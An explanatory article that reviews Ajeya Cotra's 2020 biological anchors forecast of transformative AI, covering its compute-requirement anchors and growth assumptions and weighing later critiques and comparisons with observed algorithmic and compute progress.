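# The biological anchors forecast of AI timelines in retrospect

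## What the 2020 forecast said and how it worked

Biological anchors, or bio anchors, is a method of forecasting when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, devised it and posted it online as a long draft report in September 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using rough figures for brains, genomes and evolution, and projected how much computation a developer could afford in each year up to 2100. The forecast date is the year when a developer could first afford the required computation. Her median was around 2050. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), called the report "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s".

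Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, had asked Cotra for the report, according to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. She did most of the work between May 2019, three months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3. Cotra wrote in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where "TAI" means transformative AI, that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had advised her on technical questions but that the conclusions were her own. In the post that released the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media.

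Cotra defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She pictured a single trained model, running in many copies, that would raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. She forecast when some developer could afford to train that model, which may not be when anyone builds it. A developer with enough money might still lack the data or training environments, or struggle to make the model reliable. Someone might also find a cheaper way to build transformative AI before then.

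### From a brain to a training bill

The forecast measures the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, it takes. These totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, where 1e23 is a one followed by 23 zeros and each factor of ten is an order of magnitude. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, was the largest training run of 2019. It took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

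Cotra's main argument starts with the computing power of the human brain, which she put at about 1e15 FLOP per second, drawing on a study by Joe Carlsmith. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would be less efficient than a brain and need ten times as much, or 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. Neural networks of the period had a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters (the values that training adjusts), which implied that the model would have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than a human brain has synapses.

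Larger networks also need more data to learn from, so the training bill is a product:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The bracketed term is the number of data points the model must learn from. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly six times the data. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model must process to get one unit of training feedback.

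H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, and the computation needed for training rises in direct proportion to it. Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, illustrates the idea with essay writing. A developer can give a model a million tries at reading a half-finished essay and adding a good next sentence, or a million tries at writing a whole essay. Each try at a whole essay takes far more computation. But if a model that writes good next sentences can produce a good essay one sentence at a time, developers don't need to train it on whole essays.

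Cotra's example was a small model, with about 3 billion parameters, that learns to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person. Assuming one hour of play per unit of feedback, she estimated that training would take 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. With one second of play instead, the same formula gives a cost under $60,000.

Cotra's argument for a long H was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human, and the systems of 2020 were far less efficient. AlphaStar had needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while a professional player needs a few years. She doubted that researchers could close the gap with a hand-written learning algorithm, and thought they would probably have to train the ability to learn, which is called meta-learning. Animals evolved that ability through natural selection, which gives feedback once a generation,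 and this suggested horizons of months or years.

She also suggested that a model could get around this by imitating human experts, by taking frequent ratings from human overseers who know which actions lead to good results later, or by learning short steps of reasoning and chaining them together. OpenAI's system for the video game DOTA trained with a horizon of about two minutes but beat strong human players in matches of around 20 minutes, because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

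Alexander credited the report with bringing "time horizons" into common use, but most people now use the phrase for a different measure, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) explained that this is the amount of human labour the model can replace at a 50% success rate, and that the model itself usually works much faster. METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

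METR's time horizon is a test result for a finished model, while effective horizon length is a property of the training problem and enters Cotra's formula for training compute. A model could in principle learn almost everything from feedback that arrives every second and still complete tasks that take a person hours. Cotra's scenarios require more or less training compute depending on how far they assume skills learned over seconds carry over to tasks of hours or weeks.

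### The six anchors

Each anchor is a hypothesis about the compute requirement, meaning the training FLOP that transformative AI would need with the methods of a stated year, here 2020. Cotra divided the possible horizons into short, medium and long, which gave her three "neural network" anchors. The rest of the formula comes to very roughly 1e30 FLOP for each second of horizon, so these three anchors differ almost entirely because of horizon length. She added three more anchors that use biology in other ways.

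| Anchor | Reasoning | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Ceiling on algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upward for less efficient machine learning | 5% | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short-horizon neural network | Roughly brain-sized network; feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% | 1e31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
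| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5e8); feedback after 1 to 32 years | 10% | 3e33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Roughly brain-sized network; feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3e34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long-horizon neural network | Roughly brain-sized network; feedback after about a year | 15% | 1e38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
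| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, and assumed that in that case nobody develops transformative AI this century. (Some later summaries print the short- and long-horizon weights the wrong way round.)

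The weights are judgements, as Cotra acknowledged. She treated the long-horizon anchor as the naive default and gave an 80% chance that it or something needing less compute would work. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she thought workarounds could plausibly cut a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, but was less sure they could cut it by five or six. The genome anchor rests on the observation that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than every possible wiring of a brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, but she thought the genome was a reasonable hint about how much of a model's learning has to happen over long horizons.

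For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 1e16 seconds of evolutionary history by 1e25 FLOP per second. For the second number, she assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm and that 1e21 of them were alive at any time. She spent less time on this estimate than on any of the others.

Cotra discounted the lifetime anchor most. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs 1e24 FLOP, ten times AlphaStar's total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 had processed about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. She then argued from efficient markets that if a training run of AlphaStar's size could produce a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She therefore ruled out every requirement below 1e23 FLOP and discounted those up to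 1e27. This raised the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28 and removed about 30% of the anchor's probability. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed.

Combining the six anchors gives a distribution whose middle is near 1e35 FLOP. Cotra said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### When the requirement becomes affordable

Three trends then close the gap, and Cotra gave them much less attention than the requirement. The first is algorithmic progress, the fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower halving, every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, because researchers had worked directly on reducing the computation needed for image classification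 and were less likely to be doing the same for a transformative task. She also capped the total gain, as the table shows.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that the amount would double every two and a half years before levelling off late in the century. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from a few million dollars to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. She based the cap on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, which suggested that a government might spend around 0.75% of GDP for about four years, and on her view that transformative AI would be worth more.

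Effective compute combines the three trends into one number. It is the physical FLOP of a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. For example, a run of 1e27 FLOP, using algorithms 100 times as efficient as those of 2020, has an effective compute of 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. The requirement can then stay fixed at its 2020 level while effective compute grows towards it.

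The gap between AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and the target of 1e35 FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, it gains log10(3.6), or about 0.556, orders of magnitude a year. Closing the gap then takes 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, or about 22, which gives a date of 2042.

The full model gave a date roughly a decade later than that because its growth slows down. In the medium-horizon figures, a burst of spending before 2025 multiplies effective compute by roughly five to seven each year. From 2025, spending grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, hardware by 1.3 and algorithms by 1.4, for a combined factor of about 2.6. Spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s. Algorithmic gains reach their thousandfold ceiling at about the same time, after twenty years of halving the compute required every two years. Growth then comes only from cheaper hardware and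 3% economic growth, which together give a factor of less than 1.4 a year. At that pace, another order of magnitude takes over seven years, compared with under two in the constant-growth example. Cotra's curves approach their limits gradually, so some of the slowdown comes earlier.

### The probabilities

The requirement is a distribution, so the forecast is too. The model gave about a 5% chance that training would be affordable by 2028, 11% by 2032, 15% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

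Sources give the median as anywhere from 2050 to 2053. The model's curve crosses 50% in 2052, the year given in Astral Codex Ten's first review. Cotra's own median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050. She thought the reasons for delay (missing data, unreliable models, a stall in research) roughly cancelled the reasons to expect it sooner, and she chose a round number to avoid implying false precision. The curve also rises by only about three percentage points between 2050 and 2052, so a small revision to a draft input or a different rounding convention can move the crossing by a year. Karnofsky rounded more coarsely and wrote of about a 50% chance by 2055.

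Cotra thought the model probably overstated the chances of transformative AI in the first few years, because there would be little time to overcome unforeseen obstacles. She thought it probably understated them more than fifty years out, because by then researchers might have found approaches that didn't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. After varying her inputs, she judged that the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. Her own median has since moved to before 2040.

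## The case that the framework was sound and its inputs too slow

In February 2026, Scott Alexander defended the method of bio anchors in an Astral Codex Ten retrospective. He accepted that the headline date now looks about twenty years too late, but thought nearly all the reasoning behind it had held up. AI improved because developers trained bigger models in bigger data centres, as Cotra had assumed. Better algorithms multiplied the effect of computation, so effective compute was a sensible measure of progress. He thought even the anchors averaged out to something reasonable. The forecast failed because effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold, and most of the gap came from one input, algorithmic progress.

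The constant-growth example gave 2042 at 3.6-fold growth a year. At 10.7-fold, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in under 12 years, around 2032. Most of that shift comes from algorithmic progress, at least in this simplified version. Correcting only Cotra's figure for it gives 2033, while correcting only her figure for physical computation gives 2038.

### Forecast and outcome, input by input

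The figures below are yearly multiples, so 1.3 means growth of 30% a year.

| Input | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Rises to $1 billion by 2025, then 1.4 | About 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | No separate term | Runs grew longer |
| Physical compute (the inputs above combined) | About 2.8, implied by the total | 3.6 |
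| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The outcomes rest on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs. John Crox used these estimates in 2025 to update Tom Davidson's model, an extension of Cotra's, and Alexander took them from Crox. In Alexander's account, both forecasters ignored the length of training runs. That seems a little harsh on Cotra, who forecast spending on a whole run, because longer runs cost more and her figure therefore already covers their length.

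In his own version of the comparison, Crox set forecast growth of 2.5-fold a year against actual growth of 12-fold. The 2.5 is the rate under the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, where physical compute a little less than doubles each year, software improves by roughly a quarter, and hardware also improves slowly. Alexander used a single forecast figure, 3.6, for both Davidson and Cotra. It falls between the two phases of Cotra's forecast, which were five- to sevenfold a year before 2025 and about 2.6-fold afterwards. For actual growth, both men put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, but Crox rounded the growth of physical compute to about fourfold, while Alexander put it at 3.6-fold.

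Choosing between 10.7 and 12 moves the 2032 date by only about six months. The choice between 3.6-fold and 2.5-fold growth a year matters much more, because at the lower rate the same gap takes 30 years to close. Cotra's forecast for the years up to 2025 was much less wrong than either comparison suggests. Her largest error was expecting growth to slow so sharply after 2025.

### Spending and the price of computation

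Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 looked aggressive at the time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post Hadshar co-wrote with the institute, compares their answers with Cotra's. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the answers for later years implied that the cost would then double only every 8.4 years. The high end of their range was $70 million. Some teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, or that a shortage of data would keep language models small.

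Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was out of date almost as soon as they gave it. Epoch put GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about $400 million. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast was two and a half times too high and the superforecasters' was more than ten times too low.

That is a good result for Cotra, but $400 million is well short of $1 billion. Her spending path was too steep from the start. She projected that the largest run would cost $20 million by the end of 2020, when GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. By 2022 she had lowered her odds on a $1 billion run. In her defence, she was forecasting the most expensive run, including secret ones, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much as published ones. Public estimates can't rule out a secret run that expensive.

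Cotra's estimate of the price of computation was wrong in the other direction: she overestimated it. In a 2022 update, she concluded that her figure for 2020, 1e17 FLOP per dollar, had been nearly ten times too low. Hadshar gives three reasons. Cotra had used Nvidia's V100 chip as her reference, when the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, while large companies paid two to three times less. And she had assumed that developers would use a third of a chip's capacity, when they were getting closer to half. Together, these corrections raise the figure by a factor of about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5).

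This was a one-off correction to the starting point, and Cotra did not change the rate of improvement. A tenfold head start saves a little over two years when effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year, but about seven years once growth has slowed to 1.4-fold, so it matters most for the late dates in her distribution.

The two errors roughly cancel, so her forecast of the size of training runs was more reliable than either of the estimates behind it. At the original prices, $1 billion in 2025 would have bought 4e26 FLOP, a run that would cost about $105 million at her revised prices.

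The tournament also gives some idea of how well-informed outsiders would have filled in Cotra's model. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives a median date of around 2090. Algorithmic progress was the only input on which they expected faster change than Cotra did. They expected the compute needed to halve every 1.6 years, while she expected it to halve every two to three and a half years. The comparison is loose because their question covered only image classification.

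### How the algorithmic estimate came out so low

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who trained six open-source image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, which gives the 16-month halving time, or progress of about 1.7-fold a year.

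Cotra doubted that gains on such a narrow target would carry over in full. She also thought a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to slow the rate, and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction.

Alexander attributed the error to the choice of task. He wrote that later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was one of the easy tasks. Cotra's downward adjustment contributed less to the error than her choice of source. If she had kept the 16-month halving time unadjusted, the constant-growth example would have given 2038 instead of 2042. Reaching 2033 would have required a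 rate of progress that nobody had yet measured.

Later estimates are nearly all higher. By December 2022 Epoch AI had estimated, also for image classification, that the compute needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) found an improvement of about threefold a year for the initial training of language models between 2012 and 2023, and Alexander's table uses this figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, places models that took different tests on a single scale of capability, then estimates how much of each improvement came from extra training compute and how much from better software. Epoch AI reports the result as around six times less training compute each year for the same capability. At that rate, with physical compute growing as in the table, the twelve orders of magnitude take nine years, and the date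 becomes 2029.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher figure, 16- to 60-fold a year, from a line drawn through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor efficiency, so later models could easily beat their efficiency. This seems right, and the figure is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

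One recent experiment points the other way. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 1e19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is not far from the ImageNet rate that Cotra started with.

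Scale is probably part of the explanation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that do little for small training runs and a lot for large ones. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is a real example. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over the design it replaced grows as developers scale up. Patel and Han also left out the later stages of training and anything companies keep secret.

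If many algorithmic improvements only help at large scale, the table's rows for physical compute and algorithmic progress are not independent, because some of the algorithmic gain depended on developers having built data centres large enough to benefit from it. Cotra's model multiplies the two trends as if they were independent, which is a fair approximation while both keep rising but unreliable if spending stalls.

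The rate has also changed over time, and a single figure for algorithmic progress averages over that change. Alexander argued that progress had been smooth except for a kink in 2024, when models began to use more computation to reason before answering, but he thought the kink was too small to matter much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

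### The ceiling on algorithmic gains

Raising annual algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold brings the constant-growth date forward by nine years, about half of the error Alexander set out to explain. The rest of the delay in Cotra's full model came from its limits on growth, one of which also limits his correction. The medium-horizon anchor, the most heavily weighted, caps algorithmic gains at a thousandfold. At threefold a year, algorithms reach that cap in just over six years, in 2026.

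Once algorithmic progress reaches its ceiling, only growth in physical compute can close the gap. Even if physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the date slips from 2032 to 2036. The training run would then cost about $1.2 trillion at Cotra's corrected prices, far above her cap of 1% of GDP. Without the ceiling, the 2032 run would cost about $13 billion. Even faster algorithmic progress doesn't help, because it only reaches the ceiling sooner.

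The claim that one bad estimate ruined the forecast needs a generous reading, in which "algorithmic progress" covers both the yearly rate and the total gain available. Cotra made both judgements quickly, and it is reasonable to count them as one mistake. But correcting only the rate in her 2020 spreadsheet would not have moved the median to the early 2030s. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model likewise reached 2030 only after he also lowered the training requirement.

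### Did the progress come from compute?

Alexander wrote that improvement in AI since 2020 "really has come from compute". His own numbers support this only narrowly. They show 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and 3.0-fold growth in algorithms, so compute accounts for 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. With Epoch's sixfold estimate for algorithms, compute's share falls to 42%.

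Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided new evidence on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. He said algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, he also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run.

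Outsiders had guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on the forum LessWrong, had put the Opus 4 models at 3e26 FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he lowered that estimate to below 1e26. He also pointed out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

Outsiders' overestimates of physical compute distort its growth rate only if they got worse over time. If the estimates had always been three times too high, the trend would be unaffected. If they were right about 2020 but three times too high by 2026, the yearly growth of physical compute would fall from 3.6-fold to 3.0-fold. This correction wouldn't change the capabilities observed, and studies like Epoch's attribute to software whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Their estimate of algorithmic progress would therefore rise from 3.0-fold to about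 3.6-fold a year, and the total would stay near 10.7-fold.

Kaplan's disclosure therefore barely weakens Alexander's main comparison, and it makes the error on algorithms look larger. But it does weaken the claim that progress came mainly from bigger training runs. Cotra had forecast a run of 4e26 FLOP by 2025, and a year later Anthropic was advancing the frontier with less than a quarter of that, so her forecast was too high for at least these models.

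Alexander may still be right in a broader sense, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends almost equally on research labour and research compute. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation of all kinds in 2024, compared with Epoch's figure of $400 million for GPT-4.5. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The data centres mattered, but a good part of their contribution came from helping researchers improve algorithms. Cotra's 2020 model left out this effect and treated algorithmic progress as a trend that would continue regardless of research spending.

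Kaplan's figures also cast doubt on the idea that one number can track progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and developers use it to judge how much extra compute has improved a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can account for gains like these. Such gains can still count as "algorithmic progress", but that category then covers every improvement that didn't come from a larger training run.

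### The early critics of the inputs

Two critics worried about these inputs well before the outcome was known. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. He added, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. He complained that Cotra had put her effort into the wrong parts of the model.

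Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out a date from them is still useful. He also expects transformative AI to arrive before Moore's law ends, in which case the assumption that it continues would never be tested. But he granted the larger point that a complicated-looking model can depend on one or two thinly researched numbers. The number that fit this criticism was one Nostalgebraist had mentioned in passing, rather than his main example.

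Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident. Cotra had given the 2020 requirement a very wide distribution, but she entered the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as fixed values. Alexander agreed that using distributions for these inputs might have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which could have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. Using distributions would also have put more probability on early dates. Cotra's model gave only about an 8% chance that training would be affordable by 2030.

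It is less clear that this would have corrected the median. The halving times Cotra cited in 2020 ranged from 13 to 36 months. The fastest is equivalent to about 1.9-fold progress a year, which gives 2037 in the constant-growth example. A distribution built from that range would have put more weight on early dates, but its central rate would still have been well below threefold a year. To do better, she would have needed to doubt that image classifiers were a guide to language models at all, when hardly anyone had measured progress in language models.

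## The case that the method could not have worked

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the inputs to Cotra's forecast did not determine when human-level AI would arrive, so better estimates of them would not improve the forecast. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety research institute MIRI, wrote the essay as a series of imagined arguments with forecasters from 1988 onwards. He thought the date depended on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power, but nobody has a good way to measure the growth of knowledge, and he thought people knew almost nothing about how knowledge reduces the computing power needed.

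### Whether a brain is any guide

Yudkowsky argued that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody forecasts AI by asking when computers will have a 20-watt supply, because the difference in how they use energy is obvious. He thought comparing their computation only seems more sensible because people don't understand how a brain, or a future AI, turns computation into intelligence.

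This is a little unfair to Cotra, because computation has been a good predictor of how well neural networks perform. Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that these scaling laws have mostly held since 2020. But scaling laws describe how one family of methods improves, not which point on the curve corresponds to a human, so Cotra needed biology to estimate that point.

Yudkowsky's main precedent was a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 1e13 operations per second, and forecast that supercomputers would match it, and strong AI would follow, around 2010. The hardware arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Later forecasters used the computation needed to evolve a brain rather than to run one, about 1e43 operations in one version. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the mistake with a third biological quantity, the computation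 needed to train a brain-sized network.

Karnofsky replied that Moravec had done rather well. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's forecast, made 42 years earlier, will have been 20 years too early. That is better than the common assumption in 1988 that no such AI was expected in the foreseeable future.

Yudkowsky expected Cotra's date to be too late rather than too early. Researchers accumulate knowledge and rarely lose it, so the computation needed to build an AI keeps falling. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that it halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past and found it implied that programmers with the methods of 2006 could have reached professional level at Go by using 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that did so a decade later. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train deep networks,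 so they had no good way to use the extra computation. If the requirement instead fell threefold a year, the 2006 methods would have needed 59,000 times AlphaGo's computation, and it isn't obvious that even this would have been enough.

Yudkowsky himself raised a weak point in his argument about the direction of the error in Cotra's forecast. If her recipe would work, her date is a rough upper limit and carries some information, but if it wouldn't, her date could be too early. Yudkowsky accepted this. He thought the biological estimate provided very little information about when AI would arrive, and he had separate grounds for thinking Cotra's dates were too late. He repeated both points on LessWrong in December 2025, adding that saying "I don't know" is better than giving a wrong answer.

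Events so far support him on the dates. They are weaker evidence that the method is uninformative, because a sound method with a bad estimate of algorithmic progress would have been wrong in the same direction.

Yudkowsky's own dates may also prove wrong. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would wipe out humanity by the start of 2030, though Astral Codex Ten described the odds as not totally serious, and Yudkowsky warned people against reading much into them. In December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which suggests a date around 2028. If the event comes after 2040, Cotra's 2050 will have been closer than his 2030, assuming his dates count as forecasts. An arrival by 2036 would count against Cotra, but not overwhelmingly. She gave it a 15% chance, so someone who gave it 50% would have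 assigned it a little over three times the probability she did.

### Limits on the date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the method. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model describes, and that the model leaves out factors that are certain to matter. He still thought the method could show which forecasts were hard to defend. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, because developers would by then be able to afford enormous training runs and would have had 40 years to solve other problems. He put the chance at two in three by 2100 and at 10% or more by 2036, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the 2036 figure above 50%.

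The method supports Karnofsky's late limits much better than his early one. Cotra argued that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well develop it by that route or a cheaper one. Her argument is a reason to expect transformative AI by 2060, but it can't rule out a cheap route in 2030. Karnofsky's 50% limit for 2036 rested mostly on his doubts about the positive case for early dates. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so some forecasters had exceeded that limit. Cotra also treated her results as a rough central estimate, not only as a limit, and published a median.

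Even the late limits assume that the recipe works. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT would stop improving at about the level he expected from GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design was a strong contender. Later results favour Karnofsky. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-4.5 scores 138, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. Yudkowsky can fairly say that he was writing about the exact GPT design and the training methods of 2021, both of which developers have since changed.

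### Nematodes and averages

A reply to Alexander, posted on LessWrong in 2026, criticized the averaging. A Fermi estimate multiplies several rough guesses, and it often works because the errors partly cancel. With five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the typical error is √5 × log10(2), or about 0.67 orders of magnitude, which is less than a factor of five. The writer estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States this way and was off by a factor of ten. The method requires every guess to be roughly right. If one is wrong by a factor of a million, careful work on the others won't correct the answer.

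Cotra's anchors are alternatives, so she averaged them instead of multiplying. The reply argued that averaging hides bad guesses without fixing them. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, and the writer thought the computation inside individual worms obviously had no bearing on how humans evolved. In the writer's view, Cotra should have taken this result as a sign that her way of producing anchors had gone wrong. The writer compared her report, admittedly with some exaggeration, to an economic forecast that gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and a 10% chance to the arrival of helpful aliens. The errors from those two scenarios might also cancel out, but including them would raise doubts about the other 80%.

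Alexander defended the forecast on Astral Codex Ten by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so removing everything except the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the result. His arithmetic is right. Cotra put 35% of her weight below that anchor and 35% above it, including the 10% she assigned to none of the six. But the anchors cancel because of the weights she chose, so the balance gives no independent support to the middle estimate. In practice her median came from the medium-horizon anchor, and the other five shouldn't reassure someone who doubts it.

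Counting nematodes is less of a problem than the reply suggests, because an overestimate is harmless in an upper limit on the computation evolution could have needed. The overestimate matters when the same figure gets a tenth of the weight in a central estimate.

### One spreadsheet, two dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, admired Cotra's model and thought everyone's timelines should be a variation on it. He recalls going through her spreadsheet, changing each input to a value he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of around 2030. He disagreed most about the compute requirement, which he thought should be much lower.

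Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the model. He asked why, if it can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition is still central to his own work.

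Nobody can settle whether Kokotajlo's inputs or his timeline came first in his mind, but some inputs are easier to check than others. Cotra's 2050 forecast required slow algorithmic progress, and later measurements showed that progress was fast. A forecaster who had used the faster rate in 2020 would have made a specific claim that turned out to be right, whatever had inspired it. The compute requirement is much harder to check, so Yudkowsky's complaint is stronger there. The LessWrong reply to Alexander pointed out that Kokotajlo's main improvement was to replace the biological anchors with his own estimate of the requirement. He kept Cotra's method of accounting for computation.

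The compute requirement also affects the forecast date less when effective compute grows quickly. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute takes about 13 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year. At Alexander's 10.7-fold it takes about seven, and the constant-growth dates for the two anchors are 2028 and 2035. As long as growth keeps up that pace, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the requirement and still miss the date by only a few years.

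### Training runs against the anchors

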